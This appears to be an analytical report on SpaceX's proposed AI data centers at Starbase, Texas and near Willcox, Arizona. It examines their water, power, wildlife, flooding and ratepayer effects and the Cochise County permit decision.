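The turbines may need more water than the computers. Water injection typically uses about 50 gallons per megawatt-hour. If the 17 Mitsubishi and GE Vernova units at Starbase use it, as most of Southaven's turbines do, they would need around half a million gallons a day at full output. The fuel cells should need very little. Oracle claims in *Project Jupiter's Water Use* (2026) that Bloom's system is filled once and needs little water afterward. Oracle has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible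 because the cells make water as they run.

### Where the water would come from

New water supplies are hard to find in the Rio Grande Valley. Texas's last sugar mill, in Santa Rosa, closed in 2024 because farmers could not get enough water for their cane. The Brownsville Public Utilities Board's *2025 BPUB Water Strategy* (2025) describes frequent droughts, low reservoirs and overuse, and lists space exploration and port operations among the industries adding to the strain. SpaceX warned investors in June that water scarcity and drought could limit its data centers, according to Ars Technica's *How some data center operators are tackling their water use problems* (2026).

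Brownsville gets 70% of its water from the Rio Grande, or about 15 million gallons a day, and the rest from salty groundwater that it desalinates. The two projects that SpaceX agreed to help pay for would add up to 18 million gallons a day. Mayor John Cowen told The Texas Tribune that they could reduce or even end the city's reliance on the river.

By these figures, Cowen is right, but only narrowly. Replacing all the river water would leave about 3 million gallons a day for growth. A sealed cooling system would use very little of that, but evaporative cooling for the turbine-powered data center alone would use more than the full amount.

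The wastewater plant is not due until 2030, and the larger project, which involves rebuilding 20 wells and drilling two more, still needed a design in August (KRGV). SpaceX wants its computers running well before 2030. Brownsville's utility also plans a reservoir beside the river that would raise its storage to 616 million gallons (Texas Water Development Board, 2026), enough to cover about six weeks of the city's river use. That would help in a short interruption but not in a drought lasting years.

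SpaceX's payments do not give it water capacity, a share of the new plants or credit toward its future water bills, according to WaterTech Online's *Brownsville approves $220 million water infrastructure agreement with SpaceX*. SpaceX could still become a large customer because the agreement allows it to buy water on ordinary terms. Even so, the city would be better off with the projects. Commissioner Gustavo De Leon said in August that Brownsville had to find money for water where it could, and a new data center elsewhere in the county would have increased demand without bringing $220 million.

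### Ocelots, wetlands and federal law

Most of the tract is still zoned for heavy industry from when it was part of Brownsville, and the rest is agricultural. It lies between the city landfill and other industrial land, so building there would do less damage than building on the coast around the launch pad. But it is close to wetlands and scattered parts of the Lower Rio Grande Valley National Wildlife Refuge.

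The ocelot, a spotted wild cat about twice the size of a house cat, is the area's best-known endangered animal. Only about 100 remain in the United States, all in South Texas. They live in dense thorny brush, and cars are one of their leading causes of death. SpaceX expects roughly 5,550 construction workers, who could make about 11,100 car trips a day if each drove alone. Commuters from Brownsville would reach the site before passing most of the refuge land along Highway 4, but workers traveling between the data center and the rocket site would drive past it.

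In June, conservation groups sued to block a separate land deal between SpaceX and the refuge, arguing that test launches scatter debris in ocelot habitat, according to Garcia's *Conservation Groups Sue to Block SpaceX Land Deal in Texas Wildlife Refuge* (2026). That case depends on the federal government's ownership of the refuge, so opponents have fewer options at the data center site, which is private land.

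| Federal law | When it applies | Likely effect at the data center site |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | A project needs federal land, money or approval | No environmental study unless SpaceX needs one of these |
| Clean Water Act, section 404 | A builder fills federally protected wetlands | SpaceX would need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which would also require an environmental review |
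| Endangered Species Act, section 7 | A federal agency approves or funds a project | The Corps would have to consider protected species before issuing a wetlands permit |
| Endangered Species Act, section 9 | Anyone kills or injures a protected animal | Applies on private land, but requires no review in advance |

TCEQ is a state agency, so its air permits do not trigger a federal environmental study. SpaceX's rocket launches require federal approval, so the launch site has gone through environmental reviews that the data center may avoid.

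Wetlands therefore give opponents their best chance of a federal review. In 2023 the Supreme Court limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters such as rivers and seas. The tract runs from Highway 4 to the edge of the port, so it could include wetlands that qualify, but SpaceX might be able to build around them.

### Floods, storms and noise

The land near the ship channel is low and flat. In March 2025, a storm dropped around 20 inches of rain on parts of the Valley and flooded thousands of homes. A ten-inch storm would drop about 120 million gallons on the 444-acre site, which SpaceX would have to hold or drain. More of that water would run off pavement and roofs onto neighboring land than runs off the fields now. Starbase sets the building rules for the site, but some of the runoff could end up outside the city.

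A strong hurricane could also push seawater up the channel. SpaceX can raise its equipment to protect it, and has a strong financial reason to do so. The greater concern for neighbors is that the catalysts need ammonia, which is toxic and could leak from a damaged tank, so the plant's emergency plans should be public.

Noise is likely to be a smaller problem than near Memphis. Sound from a plant drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would be 18 decibels quieter four miles away than half a mile away. Starbase would also have less than half of Southaven's peak turbine capacity, which lowers the noise by another 4 decibels. Together, these differences would make the plant sound roughly a quarter as loud in eastern Brownsville as the Southaven plant does to its closest neighbors. Residents might still hear a low hum on calm nights. Dry cooling would add the noise of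 many large fans, and animals beside the site would be exposed to the noise at close range.

Dust may be a nuisance sooner. Simon reported that Omaira Garcia, who has a small ranch in Abilene, first learned of construction nearby when clouds of dust reached her land.

### Can an off-grid plant raise electricity bills?

Scott reports that the data center has no planned connection to the grid, so other customers would not have to pay for new power lines to serve it or compete with it for electricity. The Network's warning about energy bills is wrong on those two points.

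The plant could still raise bills by making gas more expensive. At its full 5 GW, it would use about 0.75% of US gas production. If each 1% of added demand raised the price by 3% until producers drilled more wells, a gas price of $4 per million Btu would rise by about 9 cents. An efficient gas power station burns roughly 7.5 million Btu to make a megawatt-hour, so each megawatt-hour would cost about 68 cents more. A Texas household using 1.2 megawatt-hours a month would pay around 80 cents more per month. The permitted turbines alone would add less than 20 cents.

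The increase would be hard to notice on one bill, but it would total roughly $100 million a year across about 11 million Texas households. SpaceX can fairly claim that its plant would affect bills much less than a grid-connected data center of the same size, but not that it would have no effect. That claim holds only while the site stays off-grid, and SpaceX could apply for a connection later.

Brownsville's water customers might avoid higher rates. The city would otherwise have to borrow much of the money for its new plants, and The Texas Tribune points out that rates could have risen to repay the loans.

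### Residents who want the jobs

Some people in Brownsville think SpaceX has been good for the city. Janie Melendez, the teacher who praised the company for bringing jobs, also said her home had tripled in value since SpaceX arrived. Occhino notes that higher home values can raise property taxes and rents, so renters in the same neighborhood could be worse off.

The 500 permanent jobs would be a modest gain, about 0.3% of the county's workforce. Supporters have a better case if they count construction work and the rest of SpaceX's local business, but the company would probably keep building rockets at Starbase even without the data center.

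Cameron County can have data centers without SpaceX's project. Fluidstack, another AI computing company, has broken ground on a $4 billion campus there without local property tax breaks. Fluidstack says its cooling system is filled once, with less water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, and then recycles that water, according to KRGV's *Fluidstack breaks ground on $4 billion data center campus in Cameron County*. County Commissioner David A. Garza, who by elimination cast one of the three votes against tax talks with SpaceX, welcomed the project and praised the company for paying for its own energy.

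## The Arizona campus: electricity and water

The Willcox campus would use more electricity than the full Starbase project and buy it from the grid, so its neighbors could pay some of the cost. The site is beside the Apache Generating Station, a coal and gas plant near the Willcox Playa dry lake bed. The campus would be the largest data center in Arizona, according to Migoya's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*.

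### The design

SpaceX replaced its original application on November 30 and now proposes up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet each, according to De Leon's *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission* (2026). SpaceX would build them in four phases, starting in April 2027. At full size, each building would draw about 670 MW, nearly as much as Starbase's 35 temporary turbines can produce. The application does not include a dollar total comparable to the $50 billion in the company's announcement.

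The original 747 acres belong to the Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO), which owns the Apache station, and to Southline Transmission, which is developing a power line between New Mexico and Arizona. The new plan covers about 1,351 acres. All nine buildings would stand on a northern tract of about 797 acres, and 206 acres across the highway would be for parking and construction equipment.

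SpaceX also plans about 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to run the whole campus for four hours. Its gas-fired standby generators would supply only about 10 MW per building, or 1.5% of the campus's demand. In a long outage, they would keep critical services running but not the computers.

### How much electricity is 6 GW?

The campus's 6 GW would equal about two-thirds of Arizona Public Service's record peak demand, which was a little over 9 GW in summer 2026. The record a year earlier was 8.5 GW, according to *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power*. At that rate of growth, the utility's customers would take about ten years to add as much demand as the campus would. The Arizona Republic calculated that the campus would need about 2.5 times as much power as all the data centers in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix (De Leon, 2026, *SpaceX is behind a proposed 6-gigawatt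 data center near Willcox*).

Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes told Davis (2026) that the campus would need close to 20% of the total capacity of the state's power plants (*Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). That figure understates the demand, because many power plants sit idle for much of the year and a data center runs day and night. Running continuously, the campus would use 52.6 million megawatt-hours a year, nearly half of the roughly 110 million that Arizona's plants generate.

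Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative (SSVEC), which would sell SpaceX the electricity, has about 60,000 customer accounts and a peak demand of about 250 MW. The first phase of the campus alone would draw 1.5 GW, about six times that peak. That is more than all of AEPCO's power plants can produce, according to Faisal's *Arizona's Attorney General Wants SpaceX's $50 Billion AI Data Center Vote Delayed* (2026).

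Arizona Public Service is converting retired coal units to gas partly because new plants take so long to build, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *APS to convert retired coal units, adding 380 MW of natural gas*. The first phase at Willcox would need about four times the output of the converted units.

### Where the power would come from

AEPCO would supply wholesale power and transmission to SSVEC, which would sell the electricity to SpaceX. Accounts differ on the Apache station's role. Occhino reports that SpaceX said the station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW. But in its November 24 letter, SpaceX told the county that the station was not directly contracted to serve the campus. De Leon reports that SpaceX and AEPCO would instead buy power from across the Western grid.

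The larger figure probably describes how much electricity could pass through the substations at Apache, not how much the plant would generate. SpaceX has budgeted $3.6 billion for power lines and substations, which is less than the $5 billion to $7.5 billion that another 5 GW of even the simplest gas turbines would cost at the prices used earlier for Starbase.

If AEPCO built 5 GW of efficient gas plants at Apache, they would burn about 750 million cubic feet of gas a day. That is about a third of the capacity of the planned Desert Southwest pipeline, which should bring up to 2.3 billion cubic feet a day from Texas starting in late 2029. But utilities have already reserved much of the pipeline, and SpaceX wants to start building more than two years before it opens. No gas contract for the campus has become public.

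A utility executive told Davis that the campus would run largely on solar and wind and would eventually need new transmission lines (*SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*). But within a week, Davis reported in *Utility CEO* that SpaceX would not commit to renewable energy in writing.

Supplying 6 GW around the clock from solar alone would take about 20 GW of panels, covering some 120,000 acres. On a 14-hour winter night, the campus would use 84 gigawatt-hours, more than three times what its batteries could hold. New Mexico's wind farms would help, since the wind there often picks up after dark. On calm nights, much of the electricity would probably come from gas plants elsewhere on the grid, so SpaceX's "no gas plant" slogan is accurate about the site but doesn't mean the campus would run without gas.

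The batteries would be more useful on hot summer evenings, when demand is still high and solar output is falling. Four hours of storage could take the whole campus off the grid through the worst of the peak. If SpaceX had to use them that way, the comparison with Arizona Public Service's record would greatly overstate the strain on the system. SpaceX says it can cut its demand when the grid is short of power, but the cooperatives need a contractual right to require this.

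### What the $3.6 billion covers

SpaceX would pay for the grid upgrades, and the cooperatives would own them. Upgrades for the first phase would cost about $0.5 billion, or roughly $330 per kilowatt of new demand. Those for later phases would cost about $690 per kilowatt, presumably because the first phase can use spare capacity on existing lines.

The sum does not include power plants, which would cost several times as much and which SpaceX would pay for through its electricity price. It also may not include every power line the campus makes necessary. In *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an expert explains that local equipment is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that it is harder to determine who benefits from regional upgrades and who should pay for them. At 1% to 2% of the purchase price, maintaining $3.6 billion of equipment would cost the cooperatives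 $36 million to $72 million a year, which they would need to recover from SpaceX.

### How a data center changes its neighbors' rates

Many of a utility's costs, such as lines, substations and staff, barely change with the amount of electricity it sells. A new customer that pays more toward those costs than it adds to them lowers everyone else's rates.

Suppose a small cooperative has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Its members pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the fixed costs and 5 cents for the electricity, or 15 cents in all. A data center then asks for service, and the cooperative buys equipment that adds $60 million a year, bringing its fixed costs to $160 million. It expects the data center to pay $80 million of that each year through a charge on each kilowatt-hour.

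| What happens | Data center's payment toward fixed costs | Fixed costs left for other members | Other members' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | $100 million | 15 cents |
| It uses as much as forecast | $80 million | $80 million | 13 cents |
| It uses half as much | $40 million | $120 million | 17 cents |
| It arrives late, or leaves | None | $160 million | 21 cents |
| It leaves after prepaying for the new equipment | None | $100 million | 15 cents |

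Rates fall by 13% if the forecast is right and rise by 40% if the customer never comes. Prepayment prevents the 40% increase because the cooperative has no debt on the new equipment.

SpaceX's offer to prepay is a valuable protection, but AEPCO could still lose money on the electricity itself. If AEPCO signed long contracts for 1.5 GW at $50 per megawatt-hour, it would owe about $660 million a year. It could resell the power if SpaceX left, though perhaps at a loss. That risk is worth taking seriously because SpaceX's two largest tenants can leave in 2027, long before contracts for new solar farms would end.

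SSVEC members warned at a board meeting on November 18 that they could end up paying for the project. Chief executive Jason Bowling replied that the cooperative "has not endorsed the project", according to De Leon's *SSVEC members voice opposition to SpaceX data center at co-op board meeting* (2026).

### The contract

Utilities have several ways to protect other customers. In Indiana, Amazon would sign a long-term contract covering the full cost of building and operating a new nuclear plant (Walton, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*, 2026). In Georgia, OpenAI's contract for a 3.2 GW data center lets it cut 1 GW of its demand at peak times (Lutz, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*, 2026).

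SpaceX and the two cooperatives are still negotiating their service agreement, and the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, would have to approve it. So far, most of what residents know about the terms comes from SpaceX.

| Term | What it guards against | Position at Willcox on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment for grid upgrades | Debt on equipment nobody needs | SpaceX says the proposed agreement includes it |
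| Financial security, such as a bank guarantee | Unpaid bills | SpaceX says it would provide this before receiving power, but has announced no amount |
| Minimum monthly bill | Lower use than forecast | Not among the protections SpaceX described to the county |
| Long fixed term with an exit fee | Early departure | Not among the protections SpaceX described to the county |
| Payment of the full cost of new supply | Other members subsidizing its electricity | SpaceX promises to pay for its own power but has named no plants |
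| Power cuts at peak times | Shortages and price spikes | SpaceX says its demand is flexible, with no public rules on when or how far it must cut |

The minimum bill and exit fee are standard in recent contracts with data centers, so the agreement may well include them. Lea Márquez Peterson, a member of the Corporation Commission, said in Howland's *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets* (2026) that customers wanted proof that "growth must pay for growth". Publishing these terms would provide much of that proof.

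Even a perfect agreement would protect only the cooperatives' members. Buying 6 GW on the Western market would push up wholesale prices unless new plants opened at about the same pace, and people in Phoenix and Tucson would pay part of the increase through their own utilities.

### How much would members save?

SpaceX first advertised savings of up to 20% on members' bills, then up to 40%. On its project website, it now promises 10% to 40% to all SSVEC members for the life of the project. The application, however, limits the reduction to "qualified" residential accounts and makes it subject to negotiations, funding and state approval. One part cites an SSVEC estimate of roughly 20%, but the cooperative warns in its letter that the benefits "are not guaranteed".

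The company also advertises $260 million a year for SSVEC members on top of the lower bills. It contradicted this in a December 3 email, telling De Leon that the $260 million includes the bill relief, along with money for the cooperative's foundation and new capital credits.

The $260 million total is very large for a cooperative of this size, at around $4,300 per account. If about 50,000 households each pay $1,800 a year for electricity, a 40% cut in their bills would cost $36 million. SpaceX's top figure of $53 million for the foundation would bring that to $89 million. The other $171 million would have to come mostly as capital credits, which are members' shares of a cooperative's surplus.

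Cooperatives normally divide those credits by how much each member buys, and often wait many years to pay them out. SpaceX would buy dozens of times as much electricity as all the other members together, so most of the credits would belong to SpaceX unless the agreement had a special rule.

SpaceX could afford the savings it advertises. Including $200 million a year for AEPCO's members across the state, they total $460 million a year, or about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at full use. At the prices in Anthropic's original contract, SpaceX would earn that much from a 6 GW campus in less than a day. But the savings would be much smaller while only the first phase was running, and the county's proposed permit conditions do not require any savings.

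### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The companies promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers and to cover the full cost of grid upgrades. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment set aside for them, whether or not they used it.

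The pledge is voluntary, and households cannot sue under it if their bills rise. In July the White House expanded the pledge while Congress worked to put similar protections into law, as Patel (2026) described in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. There is reason for caution because SpaceX's water-recycling plant in Memphis, which it also promised at the White House, has stalled.

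SpaceX's offer in Arizona clearly meets the promise on grid upgrades. It is less clear that it meets the promise of new supply, because buying electricity from existing plants across the West would leave less for everyone else. The promise to pay regardless of use amounts to a minimum bill. SpaceX could make these last two promises enforceable by writing them into the service agreement.

### Dry cooling

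The Willcox campus would use dry cooling, with sealed loops and fan-cooled radiators, instead of evaporating water. At the rate used earlier for Starbase, cooling towers for 6 GW would use 72 million gallons a day, or roughly 81,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). SpaceX expects the finished campus to use 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, mostly for drinking water and restrooms.

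That estimate is believable for a campus with 1,000 workers, since it allows each about 6 to 9 gallons a day. It leaves very little for leaks or topping up the cooling loops. County staff have proposed a cap of 15 acre-feet, which is higher than the estimate but still very small for a site of this size.

But air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, as Axios noted in *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026). Radiators work best when the air is much cooler than the liquid inside them, so on hot afternoons operators may have to run chillers, which work like large air conditioners, just when the grid is under the most strain.

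Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a data center's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. The developer of a 36 MW waterless data center near Phoenix aims for an average of about 1.15 across its sites, according to Hoodline's *Mesa's Monster AI Data Hub Rises in Silicon Desert* (2026). At that ratio, 5.2 GW of the Willcox campus's 6 GW would reach the computers. If the ratio rose to 1.3 on a hot afternoon, SpaceX would have to cut computing to 4.6 GW or draw more than 6 GW from the grid.

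The extra electricity use may be smaller than that. Willcox is about 4,000 feet above sea level and usually cooler than Phoenix, though its thinner air carries away less heat. Nvidia has designed its newest systems to accept cooling liquid as warm as 113°F, which could make chillers unnecessary on most days. In such a dry basin, the water saved justifies the extra electricity.

### The falling water table

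Farms and households around Willcox depend on groundwater, and wells pump out several times as much water as rain and snow replace. The water table has dropped by more than 100 feet in places, household wells have gone dry, and the ground has sunk and cracked. Arizona did not begin limiting new irrigation there until around the start of 2025.

County Supervisor Frank Antenori said SpaceX had promised to use no groundwater, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Cochise County Chair* (2026). The proposed permit conditions are a little looser. They would ban new wells for the project anywhere in the basin and prohibit cooling with groundwater, but allow groundwater for drinking and restrooms, De Leon reports.

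Construction is likely to use far more water than the finished campus. SpaceX plans to use treated wastewater from the Apache station, or water from elsewhere, to control dust and fill the cooling loops. Much of the station's wastewater was probably groundwater originally, but reusing it should not increase pumping unless the station has to run more. The table compares the possible demands on the basin.

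| Use | Acre-feet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finished campus, per year | 7–10 | SpaceX's estimate |
| First filling of the cooling loops | 9–18, once | SpaceX's estimate of 3 million to 6 million gallons |
| Dust control and construction, per year | About 220 | Assumes 50 truckloads of 4,000 gallons a day |
| 5 GW of efficient gas plants with cooling towers, per year | About 27,000 | Assumes 200 gallons per megawatt-hour |
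| All pumping in the basin, per year | Roughly 170,000 | Approximate recent level, mostly for farms |

Supplying the campus with power could therefore use thousands of times more of the basin's water than the campus itself. Expanding Apache with water-cooled gas plants would increase pumping by about 16%. Solar panels and wind turbines would use almost no water, and AEPCO could use dry cooling at any new gas plants. The proposed ban covers new wells that serve the data center, but it may not stop the station from pumping more from its existing wells. A limit on the station's own groundwater use would cover those wells too.

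The City of Willcox, which does not oppose the campus, asked SpaceX to pay nearby farmers to cut their pumping by twice the amount of water it uses. For the finished campus, that would be about 20 acre-feet a year, roughly what four or five acres of alfalfa need. SpaceX could easily afford that, and the same deal for construction water would involve fewer than 100 acres.

### The cranes

Tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter on the Willcox Playa. They sleep standing in shallow water, which helps protect them from coyotes, and feed in farm fields by day. They often fly at dawn and dusk, when power lines are hard to see.

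The Arizona Game and Fish Department recommended burying new lines where possible and avoiding construction from October through March. County staff put neither measure in the permit conditions. The conditions would require wildlife surveys before any digging, consultation with the department, and continued public access to the Apache Station Wildlife Viewing Area, but they would let SpaceX build around the clock, with lights at night.

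A winter break would be expensive for SpaceX, because if the company started building in April 2027, it would have to stop after six months for another six. Burying high-voltage lines costs several times as much as hanging them from towers, and may be impractical for the largest lines. Markers that make overhead wires easier to see are much cheaper and can prevent many but not all bird collisions. Banning the noisiest work near the roosts around dawn and dusk would protect the birds and cost less than a six-month stop.

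The water offset could also affect the cranes. In winter they eat a lot of corn left in irrigated fields, so SpaceX and the city would do better to pay farmers to retire other crops first.

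## How Cochise County decides

SpaceX needs land-use permission from Cochise County to build the Willcox campus. On December 9, the county's Planning and Zoning Commission, a board of volunteers, can approve the request, approve it with conditions, deny it or postpone the decision.

### The special use authorization

A special use is a land use that a county will consider in a particular zone but may refuse. McLachlan (2025), Cochise County's development director, explains in *Docket R-25-04 (Special Use Appeal Remand)* that the applicant there has to show it has mitigated any harm to surrounding property.

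The county had no rules specifically for data centers until this spring. The text in Cochise County's *Docket R26-01 Data Centers* (2026), which staff presented to the supervisors in April, makes every commercial data center a special use and keeps them out of residential zones. An applicant must document its power supply and cooling system, show that utilities can serve the data center "without adversely impacting existing users" and, if no fire district covers the site, explain who would respond to a fire. The commission can attach conditions on matters such as noise, screening, deliveries and the use of reclaimed water.

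Many residents wanted a moratorium instead. An Arizona county can adopt one only if it holds public hearings first and proves that it would otherwise overload its water and sewer systems or endanger public health and safety. County staff said in April that neither condition applied, and the supervisors never took up the proposal, CALÓ News reported.

Under the April text of the new rules, the county can declare a data center abandoned after a year without operation, but it can then let the owner reuse the buildings instead of removing them. That is weaker than what Supervisor Kathleen Gomez has said the rules require, which is that an operator that shuts down must remove everything at its own cost. The county does not routinely require a bond to cover removal, but the commission could require one for a site with unusual risks. A campus with 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries seems a good candidate.

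### The staff recommendation

Planning manager Matthew Taylor recommended approval with 13 conditions. The county judges special uses on ten factors, and staff found that SpaceX's request met six and partly met two. De Leon reported that the other two did not apply because the state controls the highway.

One of the partly met factors concerns the exceptions SpaceX wants from the zoning rules. Structures there can normally be no taller than 30 feet, but staff would allow 40 feet for the computing buildings and 80 feet for water tanks and cooling equipment. Buildings and equipment could cover half the site instead of a quarter. Construction could continue all night, except for blasting and pile driving.

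The other is the effect on neighbors. Taylor wrote that dust and noise "are incapable of being fully mitigated" at this scale. That complicates the case for a permit that depends on mitigation, though the county can reasonably argue that mitigating a harm does not mean eliminating it.

Surprisingly, staff found that the request met the public input factor, even though they counted more than 1,000 comments and described them as "overwhelmingly opposed". Letters against the project fill 2,672 pages and letters in favor fill 216, although pages are a poor measure of how many people wrote. Major public opposition can justify recommending denial under the zoning rules, according to a staff memo from Cochise County (2023) about a proposed guest lodging. Staff concluded that the lodging request did not satisfy the public input factor. They may have given SpaceX credit for consulting the public,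 regardless of the response.

Staff also left the hardest technical question, whether the grid could handle the load, to others. Before each of the four construction phases, SpaceX would need letters from the two electric cooperatives about available power and the progress of state approvals. It could not connect a phase until the cooperatives confirmed that they could serve it. Opponents could argue that this falls short of the April rule on protecting existing utility customers, while SpaceX could reply that the rule lets it rely on service that "will be provided" later.

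The site plan is another weak point. The county's public notice described 747 acres, and the permit would at first cover only those. But SpaceX now wants to put all nine computing buildings on a 797-acre property, and about half of that land was not in the notice, according to figures from De Leon. County staff could add the missing land later without another commission vote, as long as the change did not make things noticeably worse for neighbors, so staff could end up approving the layout SpaceX intends to build. The commission could avoid this by postponing the hearing and issuing a new notice.

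### Appeals and a referendum

If the commission decides on December 9, opponents or SpaceX will have until December 24 to appeal to the Board of Supervisors. Cochise County's *Zoning Ordinance 25-19* (2025) allows 15 days for an appeal by the applicant, anyone "aggrieved in any manner" or the county's zoning inspector. The appellant must pay a fee, explain what was wrong with the decision and justify any evidence the commission did not see.

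The supervisors would have to hold a hearing within 60 days and decide within 90, so an appeal filed on the last day could continue until March 24, 2027. SpaceX wants to start building in April. The supervisors could uphold, reverse or change the decision. Under the 2025 ordinance, they can also send a case back to the commission once for more evidence, which could delay the start of construction.

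An appeal would probably go better for SpaceX than for its opponents. All three supervisors have signed a letter warning that "any unwarranted delay" would hurt working people in the area. A denial by the commission also may not last. In the 2023 lodging case, the commission voted 4-2 against the lodging, with one abstention, and staff then advised the supervisors to overturn the decision.

Voters almost certainly cannot force a referendum on the permit. Arizona allows referendums on legislative acts, such as adopting a zoning ordinance, but not on administrative ones, such as applying the ordinance to one applicant. In *Redelsperger v. City of Avondale* (2004), the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that a city's conditional use permit was administrative. Residents could have tried to force a referendum on the April data center rules, but they had only 30 days to collect signatures. A countywide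 vote would have been a serious threat to SpaceX. In November, voters sided against data centers in 37 of 38 local contests with complete counts, Occhino reports.

Cochise County's vote is about permission to build, while Starbase's vote on the same day concerns only financial incentives. Cochise County's supervisors are also more independent of SpaceX, whose employees hold two of the three seats on Starbase's commission. The supervisors clearly want the project, but they answer to an electorate without such ties, and voters who disagree can replace them.

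### Mayes's request and the county's reply

Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews and warned that the campus's power and water demands remained unexplained, according to Focal News' *Mayes Urges Cochise County to Halt SpaceX Data Center Vote* (2026). If the commission approved the permit anyway, she wanted it to take effect only once SpaceX had every state and federal approval, and she wanted the county to issue no building permits before then.

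Her letter appears to be a request rather than a legal demand. The supervisors replied that it contained no "legal reference or citation of authority" and that state law gives land-use decisions to counties. They argued that the county permit starts the process and that asking for expert studies first would put "the cart before the horse", De Leon reported. They also questioned whether Mayes, who had called in August for a statewide pause on new data centers, was acting for political gain.

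Board chair Frank Antenori, who signed the reply with the other two supervisors, said the county was following state law "to the letter" and treating SpaceX like any other applicant. Cree (2026), in *Cochise County supervisor blasts AG Mayes over SpaceX concerns*, called Antenori's response a sharp rebuke. The supervisors and Mayes had been fighting before SpaceX applied. In July, after a company dropped plans for an aluminum recycling plant in Benson, the supervisors had the county attorney look into whether Mayes had exceeded her authority. In November they authorized a lawsuit to obtain records from her office.

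The county is right about the usual order of approvals. Few companies would pay for detailed engineering on a site where they might not be allowed to build. SpaceX made a similar point to the commission, saying a delay would only push back the later approvals. But the county has more bargaining power before it grants the permit than afterwards, and the permit would stay with the land even if SpaceX sold it.

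Mayes's fallback proposal deserves more attention than it has received. Under the staff's conditions, SpaceX could put up buildings before the Arizona Corporation Commission had approved its electricity contract. Regulators would then be under pressure to approve the contract, because refusing would leave a finished data center without power. Her proposal would remove that pressure, but it could delay construction by months.

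If the commission refuses, Mayes cannot simply veto the permit. She has a few other options:

- Any state legislator can ask her to investigate whether a county action violates state law. If she finds a violation and the county does not correct it, the state can withhold the county's share of state revenue.
- She can sue over a public nuisance, as she did in 2024 against Fondomonte, a Saudi-owned farm that pumps groundwater in western Arizona. The Willcox campus would be a much harder target because it would use so little water itself.
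- She can ask to take part in the Corporation Commission's case on the electricity contract.

The last option is probably the most useful, because her main concern is power and the Corporation Commission has authority over the contract. The first option would require a violation of law, and she has not publicly identified one.

### What SpaceX has promised

SpaceX advertises jobs, lower taxes and lower electricity bills, but the promises that staff's conditions would make enforceable are mostly about water and safety. The table compares the main promises with the conditions that De Leon describes.

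| Promise | Enforceable under the proposed permit? |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 permanent jobs | No reported condition requires them |
| Property taxes 20% lower | No, because local governments set the rates |
| Electricity bills 10% to 40% lower | No, this depends on the electricity contract |
| One-time $250 million sales tax benefit | No, it is a projection |
| $3.6 billion for grid upgrades | No, this also depends on the electricity contract |
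| No new wells and no groundwater for cooling | Yes |
| Emergency planning | Yes, with a county-approved plan before the first building permit |

De Leon points out that the forecast of 1,000 jobs is for the finished campus and includes contractors who work there. SpaceX could build only the first phase and employ far fewer people without breaking any reported condition.

Riley Trettel, who leads SpaceX's energy and supercomputing work, told residents on November 4 that the project would bring in $30 million to $100 million in new property tax. That could pay for a sizable tax cut in a rural county. But Arizona's limits on county property taxes rise to account for new construction, so the supervisors could keep the rate where it is and spend the extra money. School boards and other local bodies make their own choices, so SpaceX cannot promise how officials will use the revenue.

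The sales tax figure looks too high. It exactly matches the county's general sales tax rate of half a percent applied to $50 billion, so SpaceX may have just multiplied the two. Arizona has exempted qualifying data center equipment from sales tax since 2013, and it taxes contractors on only 65% of what they charge. If the exemption covered the campus's equipment and a quarter of the $50 billion went to construction, the county would receive about $40 million.

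The supervisors can best secure the economic promises through a development agreement, which they and SpaceX would have to sign before the first building permit. County staff have outlined a contract that covers costs such as roads and emergency services, aiming for a project that "pays for itself". The supervisors could also ask for hiring targets or guaranteed payments. The planning commission is not voting on this agreement, so its final terms will depend on how hard the supervisors bargain.

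### Arguments for and against

Antenori made the economic case for new development in February, before SpaceX applied. Minutes from Cochise County (2026) record concerns about slow growth, an aging population and falling state revenue, which make it harder to pay for essential services. The area's three state legislators, Benson's mayor and a regional economic development group support the campus. Their argument about revenue is good, because even the low end of SpaceX's property tax estimate would be a lot of money for a county of about 125,000 people.

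Opponents are most worried about water. At the supervisors' meeting on November 24, one resident asked whether they had spoken to people whose wells had gone dry, and pointed to state maps of sinking and cracking ground near the Apache power station. Another speaker said nobody had independently studied the project's effects. *Cochise supervisors to answer attorney general's call to delay SpaceX data center* (De Leon, 2026) reports these comments. Claude drafted the article from a machine transcript, and De Leon edited it.

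One resident argued that the surrounding mountains and cold night air would trap the campus's heat in the basin, so pecan and pistachio growers would need more water. Nearly all of the 6 GW would become heat. Spread over the basin's roughly 1,900 square miles, that is about 1.2 watts per square meter, or about half a percent of average sunlight. If a layer of still air 100 meters deep held ten hours of that heat, the air would warm by about 0.7°F. The effect would be stronger near the site, where the buildings would release more heat per square meter than the midday sun delivers. The heat would have little effect on distant orchards, but a study of the nearest ones would be worthwhile.

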